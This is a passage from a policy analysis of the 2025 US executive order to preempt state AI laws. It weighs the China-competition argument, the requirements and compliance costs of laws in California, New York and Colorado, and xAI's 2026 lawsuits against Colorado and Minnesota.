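Sacks said there were more than 1,000 state AI bills, a count the White House had cut from the draft, and that California, Illinois and New York accounted for a quarter of them. He complained that the states were "running in 50 different directions". These figures show a lot of legislative activity, but not how many of the laws affect the companies that compete with Chinese laboratories. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, another of the Carnegie analysts, summarised Sacks's wider worry as the China-competition argument.

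Cruz said that whichever country won would shape AI everywhere, and that he did not want "China's values of surveillance and centralized control" to govern it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order* (2025). This gives a reason to care who leads, but doesn't address whether state laws affect the lead. At the same event, Trump said China is unified because Xi has the only vote. He presented central control as an advantage to match, which fits poorly with Cruz's call to defeat it.

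Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters, "It is pass/fail versus China", according to the ABA Journal's *Trump signs order seeking to limit state-level AI regulation*. He added, "We have the lead, we've got to maintain it."

### Investors and policy groups in favour

The order followed months of lobbying by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had argued that the United States must shed regulatory restraints to lead the global race. Another technology investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, stood beside Trump at the signing. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had warned that state laws could overwhelm a young industry and make it less able to compete with China.

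Policy groups made the argument more formally. Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, said the country needed preemption of "most state AI regulation in order to successfully compete with China". In CEI's *AI Executive Order preempts state regulation, promotes US competitiveness*, she added that much of the AI business is plainly interstate commerce, and urged Congress to write the policy into law. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation said in *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message* (Castro, 2025) that the United States "cannot win" the global race without a coherent national framework, because state laws fragment its market. Both statements were a few sentences long and gave no figures on costs or delays. Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made the more modest claim that a national approach would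 help more industries adopt AI.

The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* made the fullest case, relying partly on history. In the 1990s, Congress and the Clinton administration chose light, mainly national rules for the internet over fifty sets of state licensing rules, and American companies went on to lead the industry. R Street concluded that AI needs the same treatment. The precedent is relevant because the internet also crossed state lines and developed quickly. But the 1990s policy was both national and light, so its success cannot show which of the two mattered, and would equally support having all fifty states leave the industry alone.

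R Street also warned of a "Sacramento effect", in which California, as the most influential state, sets the rules for the whole country. The draft order makes the same complaint about the most restrictive states. This differs from the patchwork problem, in which companies must follow fifty incompatible rulebooks and no single state is in charge. Under the Sacramento effect, companies follow California's rules everywhere, so they have one rulebook in practice, and the objection is that Californians wrote it. Both problems can occur at once on different subjects, but a supporter who uses both arguments about the same law has to explain how both apply. The Sacramento effect is the better argument on grounds of democratic accountability, because people in Texas or Ohio can't vote in California. It supports the China-competition argument only if California's rules slow developers down.

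Some of the companies the order was supposed to help were less enthusiastic. Anton Leicht, also at Carnegie, found technology companies "surprisingly quiet" about it, given how often AI advocates had complained about state laws on the companies' behalf. Singer was not surprised, because he thought companies disliked legal uncertainty and the order guaranteed years of it. He said that California's frontier law was a compromise the industry had accepted, and that undoing it could leave companies worse off.

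OpenAI's record on state AI laws was mixed. In March 2025 it asked Congress for relief from 781 state AI bills. Days before the executive order was signed, it proposed a California ballot measure to regulate companion chatbots. Jon Bateman, a Carnegie analyst, noted that the Justice Department could in theory sue to block that measure under the order. A company can reasonably support one state law and oppose hundreds of others, but OpenAI evidently did not think that every additional state rule would help China.

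### Replies that deny the claim about China

Bateman denied most directly that state legislatures were "carving America into a Byzantine patchwork of laws". He wrote that immediate preemption would matter for competitiveness if they were, "but it's not true". During the supposed chaos, American AI companies had gained trillions of dollars in market value, launched new categories of product and kept a clear global lead. He found few examples of overreach in the state laws, most of which govern the use of AI in areas that states have always regulated, such as workplace discrimination. Colorado, the only state Trump singled out, had already delayed its law and was still amending it.

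This is good evidence that the prospect of state regulation had not crippled the industry by the end of 2025, but weaker evidence about the future. California had passed its frontier law only that September, New York's was still pending and Colorado's had not taken effect, so the industry had grown before the laws that most worried the White House could have much effect. Companies might also have grown faster without the threat of those laws. But the order's supporters were the ones proposing to override the states, and they offered no comparable evidence that the laws had reduced the country's lead.

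Phillips-Robins and Singer doubted that the order would do much to help or harm the American advantage. Phillips-Robins said it would affect that advantage "not very much", because the President has few means of making states change their laws. Singer attributed the country's position to capital, skilled people and policies that encourage new companies. He considered the order a distraction from these and said the uncertainty it created could add costs.

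Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) accepted the framing of a race but drew the opposite conclusion. He said that America would not win if the AI used by employers, schools and health care providers was "hallucinatory, unreliable, and dangerous". Like Albright's, his argument is about adoption, but the obstacle is a lack of trust instead of compliance costs. His argument also has a gap, because he would need to show that state laws make AI systems more reliable, not just that unreliable systems are bad.

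California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, denied that safeguards and competitiveness conflict. He said his state was building "the strongest innovation economy in the nation" while regulating AI, and he called the order a "con". California complicates the White House's argument because it hosts the leading developers and regulates them more actively than most states do. But those companies settled there long before the state had AI laws, so their presence is little evidence of how the laws affect them.

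### Replies about the President's power and method

Most of the opposition was not about China. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the order a reward to big technology companies. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, had said the draft would shield large corporations from having to take basic steps to prevent harm. Thomas Umberg, a Democrat who chairs the California Senate's judiciary committee, called it a "dereliction of duty" that would silence the states trying to protect children from unsafe chatbots. Someone could agree with all three and still think that state laws slow the United States in its race with China, since the critics' position is that the protection is worth having anyway.

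Others accepted much of the case for national rules but objected to Trump's approach. Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union agreed that state laws on hiring, housing and health care were becoming hard for national developers to navigate. But in *Three Issues with the Trump Administration's Proposed Preemption of State AI Laws* (Nabil, 2025), he wrote that the administration's response went "well beyond the problem it is trying to solve" and had an uncertain constitutional basis. He wanted officials to identify where national standards were necessary and build a federal framework for those areas. He described the policy as a bar on any state AI rules, which is broader than the signed order, but his point about building a framework first still applies.

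The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* likewise accepted that fifty sets of rules create compliance problems for companies operating nationally, but objected that the order put no coherent federal framework in their place and left a "legal limbo". This is a problem for the China-competition argument on its own terms, because companies get no certainty from a state law that remains in force while the federal government tries to have it struck down.

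Even supporters of national AI oversight wanted Congress to take over. Kevin Frazier, who favours federal leadership on AI questions that affect national security, wrote in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act* (Frazier, 2025) that every day Congress failed to act amounted to handing AI governance to California. R Street welcomed the order as a stopgap, but warned federal agencies not to use it to claim powers that Congress had not given them.

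DeSantis also criticized Congress, writing that it had not proposed "any coherent regulatory scheme" and had "just wanted to block states from doing anything for 10 years". He said he would continue with his AI Bill of Rights, a set of new protections for Florida consumers. North Carolina's Democratic attorney general, Jeff Jackson, said, "If Congress wants a national framework for AI, it should pass one".

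On 17 December, nearly two dozen state attorneys general, including two Republicans, wrote to the FCC in response to an inquiry it had opened in September. The order had made the issue more urgent. According to *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), they cautioned the FCC against any ruling that claimed to preempt state and local limits on the use of AI, and warned that courts would strike down such a ruling. If they were right, the part of the order closest to a national standard would fail because no statute authorized it.

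Lawyers raised the same problem about other parts of the order. John Davisson of EPIC noted in EPIC's *The Record* (2025) that Trump had not identified any legal authority to preempt state laws. Lyrissa Lidsky, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Florida, said that he was "usurping the legislative role". Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts", and said that venture capitalists had "cooked up" its theory of interstate commerce. Venzke argued that the Supreme Court does not let a president change the conditions on grants to states after the fact. That objection is stronger for grants that states had already accepted than for new ones.

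The order could influence states even without a victory in court. Legal experts told Northey and Clark that the threat of lawsuits and lost funding might discourage legislators from taking up AI bills at all. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said this was the purpose. Phillips-Robins expected that some Republican legislators might drop their bills to avoid a fight with the administration, while many Democratic states would want to be seen resisting it. Hari Osofsky, a law professor at Northwestern University, expected the Justice Department to sue states, and states to sue back, "in the coming weeks".

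## What state AI laws require and what they cost developers

Sacks's figure of more than 1,000 state AI bills was about right for 2025. But most of those bills never became law, and many that did don't apply to the companies that train AI models.

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 bills introduced in 2025 and 144 enacted, up from 634 and 99 in 2024. Totals vary between trackers, partly because they stop counting on different dates. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives a New York University count of 159 AI laws for 2025. CCIA's figure of 131 uses data from July 2025, before California's governor had signed the state's main AI bills.

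Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reported more than 800 bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C. by 20 March 2026. According to Brennen, states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them had fallen more sharply, from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may explain some of the decline, but he found no simple pattern by party or by the size of a state's broadband grant. Ten of the states that had not yet passed an AI law in 2026 were still in session, including California, which observers widely expected to enact some by the end of the year.

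Far more AI bills are introduced than enacted, mainly because introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort. New York legislators had introduced 131 AI bills by July 2025 and enacted five, according to CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). Massachusetts had introduced 54 and enacted none, while North Dakota had enacted ten out of twelve. Bill counts can also include the same proposal twice. New York's RAISE Act, for example, began as separate bills in the state Senate and Assembly. And since most states run two-year sessions, a bill that fails to pass in one year can be counted again the next.

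Many of the bills also concern something other than the AI industry. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that the most common subject was how governments themselves use AI, with 223 bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) classified 210 bills as industry-focused, compared with 1,033 AI-related bills on a broader list. Texas, one of the most active states, passed laws to train state employees in AI and to inventory the state's own AI systems. A supporter of preemption could fairly reply that a company has to read a bill to find out that it doesn't apply, though this costs much less than complying with 1,000 laws.

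### Four laws and two companies

The table covers two laws on frontier models, one on chatbots, and the original and replacement versions of Colorado's law on automated decisions. The frontier laws define a frontier model by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it.

| Law | Who has to comply | In force from | Main deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 | Report serious incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
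| New York RAISE Act | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 | Report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 243 | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot in the state | January 2026 | Annual reports from 1 July 2027 | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if greater |
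| Colorado's 2024 law | Developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems | Never | Annual impact assessments | None in practice |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of software that materially influences important decisions about people | 1 January 2027 | Explain an adverse decision within 30 days | State consumer protection penalties, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

Suppose one company is a frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue. The other is a startup of 20 people that rents a frontier developer's model and builds two products on it, a companion chatbot and a tool that ranks job applicants. (Few firms of that size would sell both, but between them the products bring in the laws most likely to affect a startup.)

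California requires frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity, outside assessments and the dangers of the company's internal use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

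By the day it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report an incident to the authorities, or 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger. It cannot punish employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

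Much of this was already normal practice. California's legislators noted in the law that the major developers had adopted such frameworks voluntarily, and a company can comply with the reporting rule by including the information in the technical document it already publishes with a model. More significantly, a company can now be fined for departing from its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to check each release and perhaps to promise less in the framework.

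Few companies face these duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that the law covers about five to eight. More will train models above the threshold as computing gets cheaper. JD Supra's *California's New Regulations* cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. But developers with revenue below $500 million only have to publish basic facts about their models, report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect the whistleblower rules. The law's section on fines does not apply to these smaller developers.

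New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's law. Legislators then adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires almost the same framework and the same report on each model, so a developer can write one set of documents for both states. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's.

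Only New York requires the developer to file a statement naming its owners and contacts with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and to pay a share of the office's running costs. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so the two laws could diverge further. Both states can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict, though New York would still require copies of the reports.

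The startup has no duties under either law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers.

California's chatbot law has no size threshold, so it applies to the startup. It probably also applies to the frontier developer if its general assistant can keep up a relationship with a user, because the law exempts only bots with limited purposes, such as customer service. A company must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and must keep and publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures to prevent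 sexually explicit images.

These duties are fairly cheap to build into an app, but the legal risk could be serious for a small firm. If 1,000 injured users each proved one violation, the firm would owe at least $1 million plus legal fees. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is also $1 million, but only companies with more than $500 million in revenue can face it.

The startup would also have to follow other states' chatbot laws. Fourteen states enacted one in the first half of 2026, according to Brennen. Most build on the California and New York laws of 2025, but they differ on age checks and parental supervision. California's extra protections for minors apply only when a company knows a user's age, so a startup that checks every user's age to comply with another state's law would also have to give those protections to minors in California.

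Colorado's law changed the most. The 2024 version required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk management programmes and carry out annual impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to take effect. The new law drops all three requirements, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) and Mondaq's *Colorado governor signs SB 189, significantly amending the state's AI law*.

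Under Colorado's replacement law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, a startup that sells employers a tool for ranking job applicants must give them a description of its intended uses, training data and known limitations. The startup must also notify them of material updates and keep records for three years. Employers must tell applicants that they use the tool. If they reject someone, they have 30 days to explain the tool's part in the decision, and on request they must offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 to start work on them, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 additional full-time employees.

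The Colorado law mostly does not apply to frontier developers. It exempts a general chatbot if the company does not market it for making important decisions about people and its terms of use forbid using it that way.

A company can comply with all of these laws at once, but the duties can add up, especially in hiring. In Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt, who advise on regulatory risk at the law firm Dentons, gave the example of a hiring tool subject to California's bias testing and four-year record-keeping, Colorado's impact assessments and New York City's independent bias audits. Colorado abolished its impact assessments less than four months later, and a company that keeps records for four years also satisfies Colorado's three-year rule. But an audit for New York City does not produce the documents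 that Colorado requires, so a company selling in both places needs both.

### Approval before release

None of these laws requires a state to approve a model before its release, despite Trump's talk of 50 approvals from 50 states. California and New York require a report by the day of release, but neither gives an official the power to review the report first and block the release.

New York comes closest to requiring a license, through a form of registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a state office and paid its share of the office's costs. The developer must renew the statement every two years, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The statement covers the company and not the safety of the model. The office could ask for more information in future, but the law does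 not provide for a decision on whether a model is safe enough.

Illinois legislators went further in 2026 with a bill that would require yearly outside audits of frontier models. The audits would begin in 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the startup advocacy group Engine. An audit could slow a company down if it had to wait for the result before releasing a model, but a yearly audit wouldn't necessarily require that.

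Brennen wrote in July 2026 that the Trump administration had recently restricted or delayed the release of cutting-edge models on national-security grounds. There may have been good reasons for that, but the known delays to American frontier models came from the federal government, and supporters of preemption have not named a model that a state law delayed.

### What compliance costs

Most published estimates of compliance costs cover ordinary businesses, laws that never took effect, or the whole economy. None measures what a frontier developer spends to comply with SB 53 or how long any state law has delayed a release.

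The closest comparison for a frontier developer is a federal proposal from the Biden administration, which would have required quarterly reports from companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters. The Commerce Department estimated that the reports would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) calculated that this came to 333 hours per company, or about two months of one person's time. Industry groups told the department that its estimate was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 a year.

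Even Wan's upper figure is small compared with the cost of training. I can be precise only about a legal threshold here.

The RAISE Act, as New York first enacted it, covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Wan's figure is 0.8 percent of that threshold, and the leading developers probably spend far more than the threshold. The patchwork argument would be stronger if all fifty states required entirely separate reports, which would cost about $41 million a year at Wan's rate. By July 2026, however, only California and New York had enacted full frontier safety laws, and the two laws require mostly the same paperwork.

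The most detailed official estimate concerns ordinary businesses. Before finalizing new rules under its consumer privacy law, California commissioned economists to estimate what they would cost. Rinehart reports that the economists allowed 120 hours, or $6,768, for a company's first risk assessment and $21,874 to $32,810 for programmers to adapt its automated decision systems. Later years would cost 15 to 30 percent as much. If the privacy law covered the 20-person startup, the startup would pay roughly $29,000 to $40,000 in the first year, which is a noticeable expense for a small firm but less than one engineer's salary.

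Rinehart thinks these figures are too low, partly because small firms would have to hire consultants at higher rates, which is plausible. He also asked three AI chatbots to play compliance officers, and two of them estimated 400 to 580 hours for the risk assessment instead of 120. A chatbot's guess is not evidence of how long the work takes, and Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic". In *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, he used the same method to estimate that a California bill on automated decisions would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years.

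Rinehart's ten-year totals for the privacy rules also appear to be about ten times too high. The official figures for risk assessments are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. That adds up to between $0.5 billion and $0.8 billion over ten years, but Rinehart gives $4 billion to $7 billion. His totals for automated decisions are too high by about the same factor.

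The largest job-loss estimate comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote that applying Colorado's 2024 law nationwide could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. They took a Common Sense Institute forecast that the law would reduce productivity in Colorado by 1 percent and applied the same reduction in a model of the national economy. The estimate therefore depends on that forecast and assumes that every state adopts Colorado's law, which Colorado repealed before it took effect.

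CCIA has an even larger estimate, that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue. To get the $561 billion, CCIA took a forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and credited the whole increase to preemption, in effect assuming that AI would add nothing to GDP by then if states kept their laws. CCIA got the remaining $39 billion by assuming that uniform rules would raise federal contractors' use of AI by 20 percent, a number for which it offers no evidence. The group lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive noted. It has also published a version of the calculation that comes to no more than $269 billion.

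Richardson and Tanenblatt write that PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle startup, budgeted $10,000 for compliance, ended up paying more than $344,000 per deployment, and later went out of business. They do not say which laws caused the expense, or whether the expense caused the closure. Self-driving vehicles also face road safety rules that do not apply to chatbots or hiring tools.

They also cite research from the Harvard Kennedy School in which a 200 percent rise in fixed compliance costs turned a startup's 13 percent profit margin into a 7 percent loss. If revenue stayed the same, the startup must already have been spending 10 percent of it on compliance. The example shows how higher fixed costs can make a small company unprofitable, but it doesn't show that state AI laws have tripled any company's compliance costs.

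The evidence fits the argument about startups better than the one about frontier developers, because a fixed cost of $30,000 matters to a 20-person company but is trivial to one with billions in revenue. But the argument about startups is less closely connected to competition with China.

### Local rules and the influence of large states

State officials say they know local problems and can act on them sooner than Congress can. Laws about data centres are the clearest example of this local knowledge. Idaho limited which sources data centres can buy cooling water from, and Oklahoma required electricity companies to charge large users for the costs those users create. It would be hard to write a single national water rule that suits both a desert and a rainy coast. States have also long regulated insurance, and in 2026 they enacted at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, including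 in Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington.

Companion chatbot laws are the best evidence that states act quickly and learn from one another. Two Democratic states passed such laws in 2025. Eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control followed in the first half of 2026, and most adapted the earlier laws. It is too early to know whether these laws protect children.

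States can also learn what to avoid. New Mexico and Virginia considered bills like Colorado's 2024 law and rejected them, and Colorado then replaced the law itself. But because the original never took effect, nobody found out how well it would work. Companies that had prepared for it learned only weeks before the deadline that it would be replaced. Supporters of preemption can reasonably count that as a drawback of leaving experiments to the states.

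Their main reply is that a large state's experiment affects other states too, which R Street warned of as the "Sacramento effect". Crenshaw and Richards argue that companies operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". This is largely true for frontier models, because a developer usually releases the same model across the country and publishes one safety framework on its website for readers in every state. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit bill and, according to Engine, described this process as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

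State laws about how businesses use AI are less likely to force companies to change what they do nationwide. Colorado's law protects people in Colorado, so an employer can send the required notices only to applicants there. Some companies will choose to follow one policy everywhere because it is simpler.

The influence of large states weakens the case for letting states experiment with rules for frontier models. If California's rules apply everywhere in practice, no other state can show what happens without them. But companies then face something close to a single standard, so supporters of national oversight are left to worry that each large state will add to the last one's demands, as Illinois did with audits. New York instead cut its fines and adopted California's definitions before its law took effect.

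## The lawsuits and funding threats of 2026

The Justice Department's first known move against a state AI law came in late April 2026, when it joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had brought against Colorado. In August it supported xAI in a second case, against Minnesota. Hari Osofsky had wrongly predicted that the department would sue states within weeks of the December 2025 order.

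Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, just within the thirty days Trump had given her. Her memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), put Bondi or someone she chose in charge, with members from the Justice Department's leadership offices, its Civil Division and the office that argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court.

Bondi also told the task force to consult four advisers specified in the order about which laws to challenge: Trump's advisers on AI and cryptocurrency, on science and technology, and on economic policy, and the White House counsel. None of them works mainly on national security, which is odd because Trump justified the task force partly by citing a race with foreign adversaries. The memo quotes the order on American "dominance" and the burden of fifty regulatory regimes, but does not name any state law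 or mention China.

### The Commerce list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws, due on 11 March, was meant to identify targets for the task force. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* said the California and New York laws on frontier models would probably come first. S&P Global reported that Colorado's law and an Illinois law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, were also likely targets. It also described a letter in which Evans and Langworthy argued that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national regulator". R Street's "Sacramento effect" is the same argument applied to California.

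The Commerce Department missed the deadline for publishing its list. On 24 April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the White House's four-page recommendation to Congress was the only key part of the order to have come out. Five days later, the law firm Jenner & Block wrote in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department had not yet publicly released the list. The Next Web (2026) had reported in mid-April that the department published it on time, but that seems to have been a mistake. The department does not appear to have released the list since.

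Even with a list, the Justice Department would have had to sue and win an injunction, which could take months or years, as the law firm Baker Botts told clients in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*.

The list mattered more for the broadband money, because the order tied the loss of funds to the laws that the department identified, so without a list the department had no states to cut off. In February, Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* described the loss of funds only as a possibility. Teri Olle, whose advocacy group co-sponsored California's frontier law, said she knew of no concern that the state might be denied the money. No state appears to have lost broadband money over an AI law since then.

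Even so, the threat worried people in Texas, which had approval for $1.27 billion from the programme. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group, told Roll Call that choosing between the state's AI law and connecting rural communities would be "a tremendously hard political decision". He probably overstated what Texas could lose, since the order threatened only money for purposes other than building connections. He also said Texas lawmakers wanted to "pause and wait and see" what happened with the order, so the threat may have had some effect without the administration carrying it out.

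### Pressure on Republican-led states

The White House had its clearest success in Utah, without using a lawsuit or a grant. Doug Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have protected whistleblowers and required developers of large frontier models to publish safety and child protection plans, assess risks and report certain incidents to the state. The bill had passed a committee in the Republican-controlled state House when the White House sent a one-page memo in February calling it "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gave no legal reasons, according to Roll Call.

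The bill died. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah child-safety group, told Axios that the memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". Her group wanted AI safety legislation, so she is not neutral, but the timing supports her account.

Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights passed the Florida Senate in early March. The House speaker, Daniel Perez, also a Republican, then refused to bring it to a vote and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. It is less clear that federal pressure decided the outcome there, since Perez may have held that view anyway.

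Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" by officials pressing Utah and other states to drop AI bills. One of them, Thad Claggett of Ohio, said he would keep working on his bill to deny AI systems legal personhood and might ask for the White House's views once it was ready. Dunmoyer described "a lot of disappointment" in Texas, where people felt the administration was punishing states for leading.

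Democratic-led states had less reason to give way. Olle called the order a "harassment scheme" and expected California to fight any lawsuit. Loren Furman, the head of Colorado's chamber of commerce, said she had not seen "a lot of attention paid" to the order in the state.

In terms of competition with China, the effect was lopsided. The White House helped to stop a frontier AI law in Utah, an unlikely home for a leading AI laboratory, while California and New York kept theirs. A developer that already publishes a safety framework for California would probably have had little extra to do in Utah. Stopping the Utah law matters to supporters of national oversight who worry about a growing patchwork of state laws, but it did not remove any duty that frontier developers already had.

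### xAI's case against Colorado

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026, before the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination had taken effect. According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), its model Grok counted as a "high-risk" system because people could use it to screen job applicants or process mortgage documents. The company faced penalties of $20,000 per violation.

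xAI made several constitutional arguments. It claimed that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to alter Grok's answers to fit the state's views, particularly on race. It also called the law's definitions too vague. Its argument about interstate commerce was that the law protected Colorado residents wherever an AI system affected them, and so reached developers like xAI, which had no office in the state. Finally, it claimed that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because it restricted discrimination but exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

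The complaint cited criticism of the law by Colorado's own officials. When Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024, he warned that a patchwork of state rules could "hamper innovation and deter competition". Weiser, who now had to defend the law, had called it "really problematic" in August 2025. These remarks support part of the case against the patchwork, but neither is about China.

On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the judge agreed the same day. He had to agree because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the government relied on this provision, not on any power over commerce or national security.

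The department's legal claim was also about civil rights. The department argued that to avoid liability, companies would have to monitor how their systems' results differed by race or sex and adjust them, and that this was itself discrimination. Federal employment law has long allowed claims over unintended disparities, so a broad ruling for the government could endanger federal rules as well as Colorado's. Jenner & Block noted that the federal complaint did not discuss the law's possible effects on other states, although the order listed burdens on interstate commerce first among the grounds for suing. The department's press statement did not mention the task force either.

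In the Justice Department (2026) announcement, Brett Shumate, who ran the Civil Division, did mention the race: "America's success in the AI race will depend on removing barriers to innovation". He added that laws like Colorado's threatened "national and economic security". xAI's complaint similarly refers to the "imperative of American AI dominance" near the end of its introduction. Both documents use this language to explain why the case matters, but a court could rule on every claim without deciding who was ahead in AI.

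On 27 April a magistrate judge paused the case with both sides' agreement. Weiser may not enforce the 2024 law, or any replacement passed in the 2026 legislative session, over violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within two weeks after the ruling. xAI need not make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May.

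Supporters of preemption cannot fairly credit the task force with the repeal. A working group had been negotiating changes since before Trump's order, and the Miami Herald's *Justice Department joins Elon Musk company's lawsuit against Colorado AI regulations* reported that lawmakers were already preparing a rewrite when the federal government intervened. xAI's lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, which had not yet introduced an amending bill when the company sued.

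As of mid-November 2026, the docket showed no request for an injunction and no ruling on any constitutional claim. The replacement law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the main target of the federal complaint, so the government may have little left to challenge. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Unless the court acts first, the pause will leave companies with duties that nobody can yet enforce.

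Federal officials kept using Colorado's 2024 law as an example after the state had repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a federal proposal against state AI laws mentioned the ban. Trump's order had told the Federal Trade Commission to address this complaint about ideology. The proposal could not relieve companies of duties that Colorado had already repealed, but it could still discourage other states from copying the 2024 law.

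### xAI's case against Minnesota

Minnesota's law is much narrower. It bars the owners of websites, apps and software from letting people "nudify" images, which means using AI to show realistic intimate parts of an identifiable person that the original did not show. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1 across both chambers, and it took effect on 1 August 2026. Victims can sue, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

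Minnesota was responding partly to xAI's own product, Grok. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law restricted speech because of its content and covered too much. The law makes no exception for consent, and xAI's lawyer told the court that Minnesota "would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves". According to Constantin (2026), in *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*, xAI also said that a company could be liable without knowing about an image or intending it. A hundred successful evasions of its filters could therefore cost a company up to $50 million, even if its rules forbade every one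 of them. The state replied that a ban in the terms of service was not enough if users could still make the images.

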